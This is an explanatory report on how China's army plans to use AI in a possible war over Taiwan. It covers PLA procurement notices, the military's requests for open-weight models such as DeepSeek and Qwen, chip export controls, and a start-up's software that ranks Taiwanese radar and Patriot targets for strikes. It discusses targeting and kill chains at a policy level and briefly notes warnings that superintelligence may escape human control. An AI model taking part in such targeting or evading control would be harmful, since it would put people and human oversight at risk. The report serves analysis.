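# Chinese military AI in a conflict over Taiwan, and how the danger compares with American superintelligence development

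## The Taiwan dispute and China's plans for military AI

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. It has its own elected government, army and currency, but China claims it as its own territory. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing for a possible war over the island. They want artificial intelligence (AI) to help them find targets in satellite images, propose plans to commanders, steer drones, break into computer networks and sway opinion. Meanwhile, American companies have been trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and some of the people building it have warned that nobody may be able to control it. The two dangers are linked, if only because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips the American effort uses.

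### What Beijing, Taipei and Washington say

The dispute began with the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, while the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, where it still uses that name. Beijing regards the island as territory it has yet to recover. China has never renounced force, and Taiwan's government says only the island's people can decide their future, according to *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Beijing also denies that outsiders have any say. When American intelligence agencies published their assessment of China's intentions in March 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that Taiwan was "China's internal affair", according to The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

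The United States has recognised the government in Beijing since 1979 and has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. Under the 1979 Taiwan Relations Act, it supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island. The law does not promise that American forces would fight. Successive administrations have left the question open, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The aim is for Beijing to take possible American intervention into account, and for Taipei not to rely on American help if it declares formal independence. Critics object that a Chinese leader who doubts American resolve may decide to attack.

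Donald Trump's presidency has given both readings some support. His administration announced a record $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025. He has also said that the Chinese leader Xi Jinping told him there would be no attack while Trump is in office, but Beijing has never confirmed this. A commission that advises Congress on China later warned that delays in arms sales were weakening Taiwan's ability to deter an attack, as Jiji Press's *中国、対日圧力を多角化＝台湾海峡問題「今後２年が左右」* (2026) reported. PLA planners have to assume the harder case, in which the United States joins the war.

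### Blockade, bombardment or invasion

The most detailed official American account of how China might use force is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). It covers three main military options and a campaign of coercion short of war, which would combine cyberattacks and limited strikes with economic and diplomatic pressure. China would lose less through coercion than through the other options, but coercion works only if Taiwan gives in.

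In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would cut off Taiwan's sea and air traffic until its government negotiated or surrendered. The pressure would be severe because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. The Department of War expects such an operation to take weeks or months and to include missile strikes, electronic attacks and perhaps the capture of small outlying islands. An operation that long would be difficult largely because the PLA would have to keep its forces on station throughout and decide whether to fire on foreign merchant ships that ignored the blockade, while the United States and Japan would have time to organise a response.

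A campaign of missile and air strikes would be quicker. Its targets would include air bases, radar sites, communications, and the political and military leadership. After the first salvo, the PLA would have to check whether each target still works and recommend firing again before the enemy repairs or moves it. The Department of War expects the PLA to struggle to do this in time, because several Chinese services would have to coordinate closely, and notes that the PLA has not fought in decades. Strikes alone would not put Chinese troops on the island either, so this option also depends on breaking Taiwan's will.

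An invasion could settle the dispute outright, but it is by far the hardest option. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. A fleet would need hours to cross it and would be within range of Taiwanese missiles for much of the way. By a common count, only about fourteen beaches are suitable for a large landing, and Taiwan's army knows where they are. The PLA would have to win control of the air and sea, hold a beachhead and then keep supplying it. The Department of War judges that the PLA almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft to carry a large assault force, and the PLA's navy shows no sign of greatly expanding its fleet of landing ships. The PLA does train with civilian vehicle ferries, perhaps to fill the gap. American intelligence agencies believe Chinese officials recognise that an invasion would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure",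 as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

AI could help with some of these difficulties, for example by comparing images taken before and after a strike or tracking hundreds of ships around a blockaded port. It would help little with the width of the strait or the shortage of landing ships, although large numbers of cheap drones might change how many landing ships survive the crossing.

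### The 2027 date and the current American view

The Chinese Communist Party has set modernization goals for the PLA's hundredth anniversary in August 2027. According to the Department of War, the party adopted the goals internally in late 2019 and announced them in October 2020. The public wording concerns the pace of modernization, and China has not revealed the main underlying requirements.

The link with Taiwan comes largely from American officials. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told lawmakers that China could try to take control of the island "in the next six years", according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*. Bill Burns, a former CIA director, said Xi had told his army to be ready by 2027. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. officials see Chinese attack before 2028 as increasingly unlikely* (2026) still describes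 these as Xi's "reported instructions". An order to be ready is not a decision to attack, and analysts treat the date as a marker of preparation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the PLA will meet the goal. In a December 2025 document, the Department of War wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. It also judged that China's leaders remain unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off the United States. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, read the document as showing both disruption and progress, with China purging commanders while steadily building up its military.

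In their latest Annual Threat Assessment, dated 18 March 2026, the US intelligence agencies concluded that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, have no fixed timeline for unification and would prefer to achieve it without force. The 2024 and 2025 editions offered no such judgement about intent or timing, according to Fox News. Fox also quoted Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, who objected that "intentions can change in a New York second" and would rather watch where the money and materials go. His objection is a fair warning that the assessment could soon be out of date, but it gives no reason to think the agencies misread Xi's plans in March.

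More recently, Reuters reported on 1 October 2026, in a story published by The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), that American officials also considered an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They pointed to delays in military readiness and to Taiwan's 2028 presidential election, which Beijing hopes will bring a friendlier government. The risk could grow if President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, wins again.

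All of these judgements are about invasion. The congressional commission on China was more worried about lesser uses of force, according to Jiji Press's account of its November 2026 report. The commission warned that Beijing may restrict shipping or impose a blockade if it concludes that political means have failed, and that the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for years.

### The naval deployment of autumn 2026

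A few weeks after the October story, China launched one of its largest naval deployments to date. Its navy had announced on 14 October that the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* was heading for the western Pacific to train. By 3 November, Joseph Wu, the secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, put the number of Chinese navy and coast guard vessels in the region at more than 100. Taiwan's defence ministry detected 49 Chinese military aircraft near the island in 24 hours, the most in a day that year up to then, according to El Español's *China despliega más de cien buques en el Pacífico* (2026).

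A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters anonymously that the ships came from three of the PLA's regional commands and practised attacks on foreign forces and on cities, including Taiwan's (Khaleej Times, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). The deployment was larger than "Justice Mission 2025", the live-fire exercise of December 2025 in which China simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports. By 13 November about 70 vessels remained inside the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan towards the Malay Peninsula. China called the carrier's exercises routine and said they were not directed at any country.

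Analysts disagree about whether the deployment was a single exercise. Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, described it as one of the PLA's largest exercises in the Indo-Pacific. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concluded that it was more likely several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise. The difference matters to anyone who treats the deployment as a rehearsal, because a single plan carried out by three regional fleets would show that the PLA can command a large joint force far from shore, which American analysts doubt. Separate operations that happened to coincide would still involve an impressive number of ships, but they would be much weaker evidence of that ability. The case for a single exercise rests heavily on officials in Taipei, who know the area well but also have an interest in raising alarm abroad.

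### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three kinds of change. Mechanization replaces men on foot with tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization connects those machines through sensors, satellites and data links, so that a ship can fire at a target only a distant aircraft can see. Chinese planners began pursuing it seriously after 1991, when they watched American precision weapons defeat a large mechanized Iraqi army within weeks. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) adds AI to weapons, command posts and planning. Xi called for faster progress on intelligentization at the 2017 party congress.

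The PLA's stated goal for 2027 is to speed up the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, rather than finish them one after another. A modern attack drone shows why, since it needs a working motor, data link and target-recognition software. The PLA aims to basically complete its modernization by 2035 and become a "world-class" force by 2049.

Xi restated the priority on 30 July 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the party. According to *Xi Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, he called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies", further work on the military's "network information system", and the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system". In the Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), the last phrase contains the PLA's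 own term, *zhinenghua*. "Network information system" also has a doctrinal meaning, which ORF's *Mapping the Recent Trends in China's Military Modernisation 2025* (2025), from an Indian think tank, ties to the joining of information technology, cyber operations, space and autonomous platforms. Xi also urged the PLA to meet its centenary goals and to test its forces rigorously under combat conditions. He gave no date for the intelligent system and, in Xinhua's account, did not mention Taiwan.

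The PLA's hopes for such a system follow from its theory of how wars are won. Chinese theorists describe a modern force as a system of interdependent parts and argue that the quickest way to defeat it is to strike the parts that hold it together, an approach they call system destruction warfare. Against Taiwan, the PLA could destroy the radars that guide fighters, the runways they need and the command post that sends them up, and cut the cables between these. It would not need to shoot down every fighter, because any that survived would have no orders and nowhere to land.

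AI suits this approach because choosing the targets is the hard part. The important nodes are hidden among thousands of unimportant ones, some of them move, and losing one changes the value of the rest. The Department of War reported that by the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance. Human analysts cannot look at everything these satellites collect, so the PLA's core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, relies on big data and AI to process the information quickly and find weak points in the American force.

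This is still a plan, and it assumes that the PLA has good data about its enemy. An enemy who knows the theory can scatter its forces, keep spare command posts and set up decoys. The PLA would also come to depend on its own network, whose nodes the enemy can strike.

### Kill chains, autonomous weapons and superintelligence

Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. For example, a satellite photographs a ship, an analyst identifies it as a destroyer, a drone follows it, an officer orders a missile launch, and a second drone photographs the result. The side that completes these steps faster can fire before its target moves. AI can speed up any of them, and the consequences depend heavily on which one.

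A decision-support system recommends which targets to attack, but an officer is meant to make the decision. It might rank forty radar sites by how much losing each would hurt the defender, then propose an order of attack for the officer to approve or change. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, is an early and simple example. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. The distinction between the two kinds of system is less clear in practice, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a list he cannot check adds little judgment of his own.

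Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would design chips better than the best engineers, write software better than the best programmers and plan military campaigns better than the best generals. Nobody is known to have built one. The Harpy does not need such broad abilities, and a weapon can be very dangerous with very little intelligence.

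### From request to combat

Many claims about Chinese military AI mix up wishes, prototypes and working equipment. A four-grade scale helps to keep them apart.

| Grade | What has happened | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The military has asked for a system, or someone has claimed to have one | Tenders, speeches, company brochures | Whether it exists |
| Demonstrated | Observers have seen it work in a test or display | Trials, published experiments | Whether it works against an enemy who interferes |
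| Fielded | Ordinary units have it and train with it | Exercises, deliveries to units | How it would perform in war |
| Used in combat | Forces have used it against a real opponent | Battlefield records, wreckage, official accounts | How much the AI contributed |

The grades measure how far a system has been developed, not how dangerous it is. A prototype may matter more than a fielded system. Because states carry out hacking and propaganda in peacetime, the top grade for these is instead use against a real target.

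China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so few of its weapons could have reached the top grade by now, however good they are. The lack of combat evidence is therefore only weak evidence that they would fail. Exercises, on the other hand, can make weapons seem more capable than they are. During the PLA's Joint Sword-2024B exercise around Taiwan, a drone unit of its missile force provided reconnaissance for the first time in a drill aimed at the island, according to the Department of War. That places the drones at the third grade, but it does not show whether AI analyzed the images.

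## What the Chinese army's purchasing records show

Armies buy much of their equipment by publishing notices that describe what they want and inviting companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of the notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for products connected with AI. All three researchers work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. A request belongs to the lowest of the four grades of evidence, because the buyer may never receive what it asks for. But in these notices the PLA is unusually frank about what it would like AI to do.

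China's state arms conglomerates have struggled to develop this kind of technology, so the PLA is looking for suppliers among ordinary commercial firms. It is frank in these records because companies that have never worked for the military need to hear about a project before they can bid on it.

### How CSET selected and read the notices

Almost all the documents in the collection are purchase announcements, notices of planned purchases, requests for price quotations or open tenders. The researchers identified the AI-related ones using a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with which they checked each document against a written definition. The definition excludes medical systems but includes software that may use AI, hardware that may run it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. A virtual-reality platform or a factory robot can qualify, so the total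 of 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons projects.

The same model translated each notice into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large share of the notices, looking for those on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and checked the translations against the Chinese text. They give no error rate for the sorting or the translation. They left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers, so the study has little on drones.

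The study's larger gaps come from its source material. The PLA does not publish its classified purchases, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. They did not count requests by task, because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks at once. The "persistent focus" they describe on watching the sea is therefore an impression from reading the notices, and it cannot support a claim that, for example, the PLA cares twice as much about submarines as about satellites. The notices also do not record whether a company delivered a working product or any unit adopted it.

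The work is hard to check from outside, so readers mostly have to trust the quotations. The notices are no longer online, and CSET does not cite them individually because it considers them sensitive, though the authors invite readers to ask about sources.

### Ships, submarines and satellites

In several notices, PLA units asked for software to match reports from different sensors so operators could follow a ship across the open ocean. Other units wanted to chart normal traffic using the Automatic Identification System, the radio system most vessels use to broadcast their position, course and speed. Once software has learned the usual routes, it can flag a tanker that leaves its lane or a ship that suddenly stops transmitting. When a warship keeps its transmitter off, operators need radar, cameras or satellites to track it.

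Submarines are harder to find. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies detect submarines mainly by sound. But sound bends between layers of different temperature and salinity, and a submarine can hide beneath such a layer. PLA units therefore asked for forecasts of underwater temperature, salinity profiles and a baseline of ordinary ocean noise, as well as software to recognise submarines in sonar recordings. Some wanted torpedoes with better homing, or three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. One notice described a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of sea surface height and temperature.

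Much of this would also be useful to fishing fleets and weather forecasters. Probasco and colleagues assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer. That assumption is reasonable for sonar recognition, but a navy also needs forecasts of fog and tides to sail safely.

Sensor fusion, the merging of data from several sensors into one picture, appears in nearly every kind of request. A radar satellite can image a ship through cloud, an optical camera shows more recognisable detail in clear weather, and an infrared sensor detects the heat of the engines. Software that combines their data can identify the ship with more confidence than any one sensor allows. The simplest requests were for software to clean up a weak signal from one sensor. The most ambitious were for software that would track many moving objects at once by merging feeds from drones, thermal imagers and satellites,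 some of them foreign-owned satellites. For targets on land, units also wanted to spot camouflaged soldiers and help missiles distinguish a target from its background.

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, locating and tracking targets. Only a few concerned assessing damage after a strike, although the Department of War expects the PLA to struggle with that step in a bombardment of Taiwan. The PLA may be neglecting the problem or working on it under classified contracts.

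For use in space, the PLA asked for algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits, detect unusual movements and observe satellites in high orbits from satellites in lower ones. It also wanted to predict what foreign satellites carry, and to detect and interfere with their communications. This evidence is weaker than the maritime evidence because the notices on space targeting were short and the researchers included doubtful cases. "Algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics without AI, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object under observation.

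One notice was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). That is far enough to reach Taiwan's eastern shore from the Chinese coast opposite the island. CSET discusses the notice alongside systems for coordinating autonomous machines, so the aircraft are probably drones. These figures are requirements in a tender, and no one has reported a test in which the PLA met them. Other units asked for ways to pass data within mixed swarms, which becomes much harder once an enemy starts jamming.

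The collection also includes requests for deepfakes, psychological operations and software to advise commanders. Some other requests are mundane, such as a notice for a security system that listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

### Why the requests look like experiments

Most of the notices had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. A company can adapt existing software or build and demonstrate a prototype in that time, but it could hardly develop a submarine-detection system, install it across a fleet and train the crews. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is running many cheap trials, expects some to fail, and wants to learn quickly which deserve more funding.

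The inference is plausible, but it cannot apply to every notice. An order for cameras or servers may be small and quick because the goods are already available. A modest software contract may also be one part of a large secret programme, so its price is weak evidence of the programme's importance.

Cheap trials can still lead to good weapons. An army that tries twenty ways of recognising ships and keeps the two that work may end up ahead of one that spends ten years specifying a single system. The PLA makes this harder by often requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes new firms. The rule is less of an obstacle with open-weight models, because an established contractor can download a start-up's model and install it for the army.

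### The requests that matter most over Taiwan

The requests for ways to find submarines probably matter most. The PLA is short of landing ships, so each one an American submarine sank would noticeably shrink the invasion force. Submarines could also attack the ships enforcing a blockade. Probasco and colleagues also connect these requests to Taiwan, noting that China worries about American submarines and that they could play a large part in a war over the island.

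AI's ability to help the PLA detect submarines is limited. Software cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone, and submarines are hard to hear in the strait because it is shallow and crowded with noisy ships. To train a classifier, the PLA would also need many recordings of American submarines, whose crews try hard to avoid being recorded. More sensors on the seabed might help as much as better algorithms. Even so, a modest improvement in detection could force American captains to keep further away or move more slowly, and either would help an invasion fleet.

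Tracking surface ships is easier, and progress on it would help the PLA in all three of its main options. In a blockade, its commanders would have to pick out merchant ships bound for Taiwan from the heavy traffic passing through the area. In a bombardment or an invasion, they would want to find American and Japanese warships while they were still far away.

The space requests matter because American forces coming to Taiwan's aid would operate thousands of kilometres from home and rely on satellites to communicate and find targets. If the PLA could predict when those satellites pass overhead, it could hide its ships more often, and if it could jam them, it might delay the American response. The requests for ways to spot camouflaged targets are relevant to Taiwan's mobile missile launchers, which survive by moving and hiding.

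One PLA unit that wanted AI for testing encryption named a standard that was probably MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones. That intelligence work would be slow and of little use in the first days of a war.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and the other commercial models

Many of the newer notices name commercial models, such as those from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, and the Qwen family from the technology group Alibaba. Both companies have released models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. This is convenient for an army, which can install a model on a network with no internet connection and adjust it with secret data without telling the developer.

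*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describes some of these notices, including requests for both models and chips. A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives gave more examples in November. The Indian news agency IANS summarised that report in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

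| Date of notice | What the PLA asked for | Models or chips named | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster | Nvidia V100 or A100 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| October 2024 | A model to run and adapt on an office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber personnel in Anhui province | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
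| May 2025 | Research on radar and infrared signatures | Sixteen Nvidia H100s, DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| July 2025 | A server for simulations | Nvidia H20 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
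| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

Another notice, dated 10 July, also specified DeepSeek for a cyber range. Both it and the Anhui notice use the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may belong to the same project. Soldiers on such a range practise breaking into and defending computers set up for the exercise. The training would prepare them for real attacks, but the notices are not evidence of a real attack.

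The documents McFaul and Bresnick cite are requests to deploy these models, and don't prove their statement that the PLA "is deploying" them. Going from request to deployment is easier than with a new torpedo, because the models already exist and a competent engineer could have one running within a day. Some PLA units are very likely already using them for translation and summaries. Controlling a group of drones with a DeepSeek model, which another notice requested, is much harder.

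Journalists and private analysts have found a similar pattern. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 report, and had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen. Earlier that year, Recorded Future (2025), which sells intelligence about cyber threats and so gains customers when they look serious, judged that the PLA and China's arms industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools on both Chinese and foreign models, probably including models from Meta and OpenAI. It added that general-purpose models have limits in intelligence work, and that the Chinese military is probably prioritizing versions trained for the task.

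Some of the Chinese models' ability may come from American models through distillation, in which developers put a large number of questions to a strong model and train a second model to imitate its answers. Developers can reproduce much of what the first model does for far less than it cost to build. The House Homeland Security Committee, which ran the November inquiry jointly with the Select Committee on China, says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. McFaul and Bresnick more cautiously say that leading Chinese labs "reportedly" distilled American models.

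The PLA can wait for a civilian lab to distil an American model and release the result, or its own researchers can do the distilling, which a second Reuters review examined in July 2026. Either way, the new model may gain skills such as programming, translation and planning. It would not gain the ability to recognise an American submarine by its sound, because the American model lacks that ability too. For its most specialised military tasks, the PLA would still have to gather its own data.

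### The House report and the visits to Zhipu

The November report is mainly about American businesses, and military purchasing is a side issue. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees wanted to know why American companies were building products on Chinese open-weight models and whether Washington was doing enough to offer an alternative.

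The most serious claim about the military concerns Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the Beijing company that develops the GLM models. According to IANS, the committees reported that people associated with a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees believe the unit handles signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a line of contact between Zhipu and the unit.

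In American intelligence writing, moderate confidence usually means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is too limited to support a firmer judgement. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have been buying software, asking for changes to a model or attending a sales presentation. The report's classified annex may contain more detail, but outsiders cannot assess it. The committees were careful about the purchasing records and did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

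The United States also restricted Zhipu's access to American technology in 2025, alleging that the company had helped the Chinese military with AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis". Four of Zhipu's founders also worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that Britain's MI5 later tied to China's main civilian spy agency, according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. It is unclear what the founders knew about the institute, and the spy agency is not part of the PLA.

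The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, want the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and to support American open-weight models instead. They consulted leading AI developers, some of whom compete with the Chinese companies. Both facts give the chairmen a reason to choose the most alarming purchasing notices, but don't make the notices false. The chairmen would have had little reason to invent a request for help with medical records, for example.

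### Do American chips matter to the PLA?

Large AI models are mostly trained on graphics processors, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. The US government has restricted sales of the most powerful GPUs to China since 2022, partly to keep them from the PLA. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the military danger is small. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and that China does not need them to build its military. An army has good reason to avoid parts that an enemy designed and could stop supplying in a war. But Huang also has a large commercial interest, because the restrictions reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

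McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA, whatever it ought to do, keeps requesting advanced American-designed AI hardware, with hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026. The request for sixteen H100s is the clearest example because the chips were under export control and the notice included their purpose. A PLA laboratory wanted to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, which can help a missile recognise an aircraft or help an aircraft avoid detection.

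These requests are evidence that the PLA wants at least some American chips. They do not show how many it has, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot measure the scale of use. They also found that many notices require domestic technology. Their article openly advocates tightening the restrictions, and it was published as a House committee prepared to discuss bills that would do so.

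Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary servers. A laboratory with two servers could run the models it named and adjust them for its own research, but it could not train a leading model from scratch. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on about two thousand Nvidia chips. An order for sixteen is very hard to stop, because a middleman can get that many through customs or rent them abroad. At least one unit was willing to rent, since the July 2024 notice sought supercomputer time with V100 or A100 chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to block remote access by Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

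CSET's stronger argument is indirect. China's best models come from commercial labs, which have trained many of them on American-designed chips, and the PLA asks for those models. If restrictions slow the labs down, the PLA will get each improvement later. This argument does not depend on American chips reaching military bases, and Huang's point about reliability does not address it.

It does depend on how badly the labs still need Nvidia. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in 2026 that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon were still behind and that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced products, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. But The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reported that Zhipu said in August it had tested a new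 low-cost model, GLM-5.3-Flash, entirely on Chinese-made chips. Testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Zhipu also has a reason to advertise its independence, since the United States has already cut it off from American technology.

Huang is probably right that China can build a dangerous military without Nvidia's chips, since missiles, ships and most sensor software need few of them. CSET is probably right that China's general-purpose models would improve more slowly without the chips, and that the delay would affect the PLA. The delay would matter more in a war over Taiwan if the PLA uses those models to find and strike targets than if it mainly uses them to translate documents. Tighter chip controls wouldn't stop the PLA from using the DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can already download.

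## Software that plans strikes on Taiwan and advises Chinese commanders

A Chinese company has advertised software that picks which Taiwanese radar to bomb first, which could matter far more than a model that saves staff officers time by translating documents. BladeAI, a start-up in Shaanxi province, put a promotional clip of just under three minutes on its website in September 2026. It shows the company's software planning an air campaign to cripple Taiwan's defences within 48 hours. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, found the clip and took it to the British newspaper The Telegraph, which reported on it around 1 December.

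### BladeAI's nine-phase plan

The plan aims to blockade the central and northern Taiwan Strait by air and sea, according to the Indian outlet NDTV Profit, which summarised The Telegraph's report. In "phase 0" the software sets the objectives and chooses the weapons, including J-16 fighters armed with KD-88 missiles, which strike surface targets, and YJ-91 missiles, which can home in on radar signals. The software then reviews Taiwan's air and naval forces and the weather.

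The software then carries out reconnaissance. It tracks Taiwan's early-warning aircraft and most advanced fighters, checks which ground radars and air-defence batteries are working, and inspects the runways at two large air bases. It briefly sorts possible targets by whether Chinese aircraft can reach them. The screen then displays "kill chain generation" in Chinese.

Weber found the fourth phase the most striking because the software ranks Taiwan's most valuable targets and rates their vulnerability. An early-warning radar in forested mountains ranks first, followed by Taiwan's nine Patriot PAC-3 batteries, which shoot down ballistic and cruise missiles, then Chiayi air base in the west and Hualien air base on the east coast. The order follows the logic of system destruction warfare, since losing the radar would give the Patriot crews less warning and losing the Patriots would expose the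 runways.

For each target, the software lists methods of attack, from jamming to physical destruction, and the Chinese weapons needed. It then draws up a schedule that begins with reconnaissance, continues with fighter patrols to shoot down Taiwanese aircraft, and includes a review after 24 hours.

At that review China still has 32 "air platforms", 32 missile launch positions and three naval formations, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Taiwan still has six air platforms, six launch positions and four airports. Nobody can work out the losses without the starting totals. Taiwan's air force has several hundred combat aircraft, so if each air platform is one aircraft, either the software predicts near-total destruction in a day or the scenario began with a small part of each side's forces. A platform may instead be a squadron or some other unit.

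In the last phase, the software offers a conservative, an aggressive and a balanced plan, and recommends the balanced one. It predicts this plan would weaken Taiwan's radar signals by more than 70%, destroy 80% of the PAC-3 batteries and damage the runways at Chiayi and Hualien. Since 80% of nine batteries is 7.2, the figure may be an average over many simulated runs or a share of launchers rather than batteries.

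An officer would still choose among the three plans, but the software would have written all of them. People offered a cautious, a bold and a middle option tend to take the middle one, so the officer would probably lean towards the plan labelled "balanced" before reading the details.

### Missing forces and an unnamed academy

Weber noticed that the clip includes electronic warfare but no cyberattacks, and that it ignores the likelihood that nearby American and Japanese forces would intervene. Leaving out the Americans matters most, because a plan that looks good over 48 hours against Taiwan alone could leave the J-16s short of missiles just as American aircraft arrive.

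Meia Nouwens, who studies China's armed forces at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, pointed out that the software concentrates on winning control of the air and fighting across the strait. It gives little attention to China's navy or to Taiwan's east coast, where Beijing has been sending more ships. A 48-hour result can also leave out a lot. At Hualien, on that coast, fighter jets can shelter in tunnels inside a mountain, so damage to the runway would trap many of them without destroying them, and engineers can fill the craters.

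According to Okaz's *48 ساعة لحسم المعركة.. محاكاة صينية تكشف سيناريو السيطرة على تايوان*, Nouwens thinks the narrow scope may be deliberate if the software is meant for training officers rather than as a final invasion plan. A military instructor might leave out the American fleet so that officers can concentrate on one part of the problem.

The reported customer fits her reading. BladeAI claimed on its website that it had sold a target-identification system to a PLA academy, according to Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială chineză simulează un plan în nouă etape pentru cucerirea Taiwanului*. That system would be only one component of the simulation software, and press accounts do not name the academy. BladeAI recently removed the claim, perhaps to protect a real customer or because it had exaggerated. Even a classroom tool could matter in the long run because, as Nouwens told The Telegraph,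 PLA academies develop doctrine as well as teaching it.

A company's promotional video is the lowest grade of evidence. This one does not show whether the software calculated its results or a designer typed them in. The description of the radar fits the large American-made station on Leshan, a mountain in northern Taiwan, and an analyst with public maps could have chosen the same four targets without AI. Finding the Patriot batteries again after they had moved would be much harder, and the video contains no evidence that the software can do it.

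Weber said other Chinese companies sell simulations of submarine warfare or of battles in the South China Sea, but none had been so explicit about Taiwan. Nouwens was not very surprised, since Western armed forces use simulations too.

### Computer wargames and strike planners

The PLA has used computer wargames since the 1990s, largely because few of its officers have fought in a war. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, report that PLA leaders distrusted the clumsy early programs and that the army made a new effort in 2007 to build better ones. Developers later added artificial players. One program, AlphaWar, was inspired by AlphaStar, the AI that Google's DeepMind built to play the video game *StarCraft II*. Another program, Mozi, lets developers train AI agents and imitates a commercial wargame that many NATO countries use.

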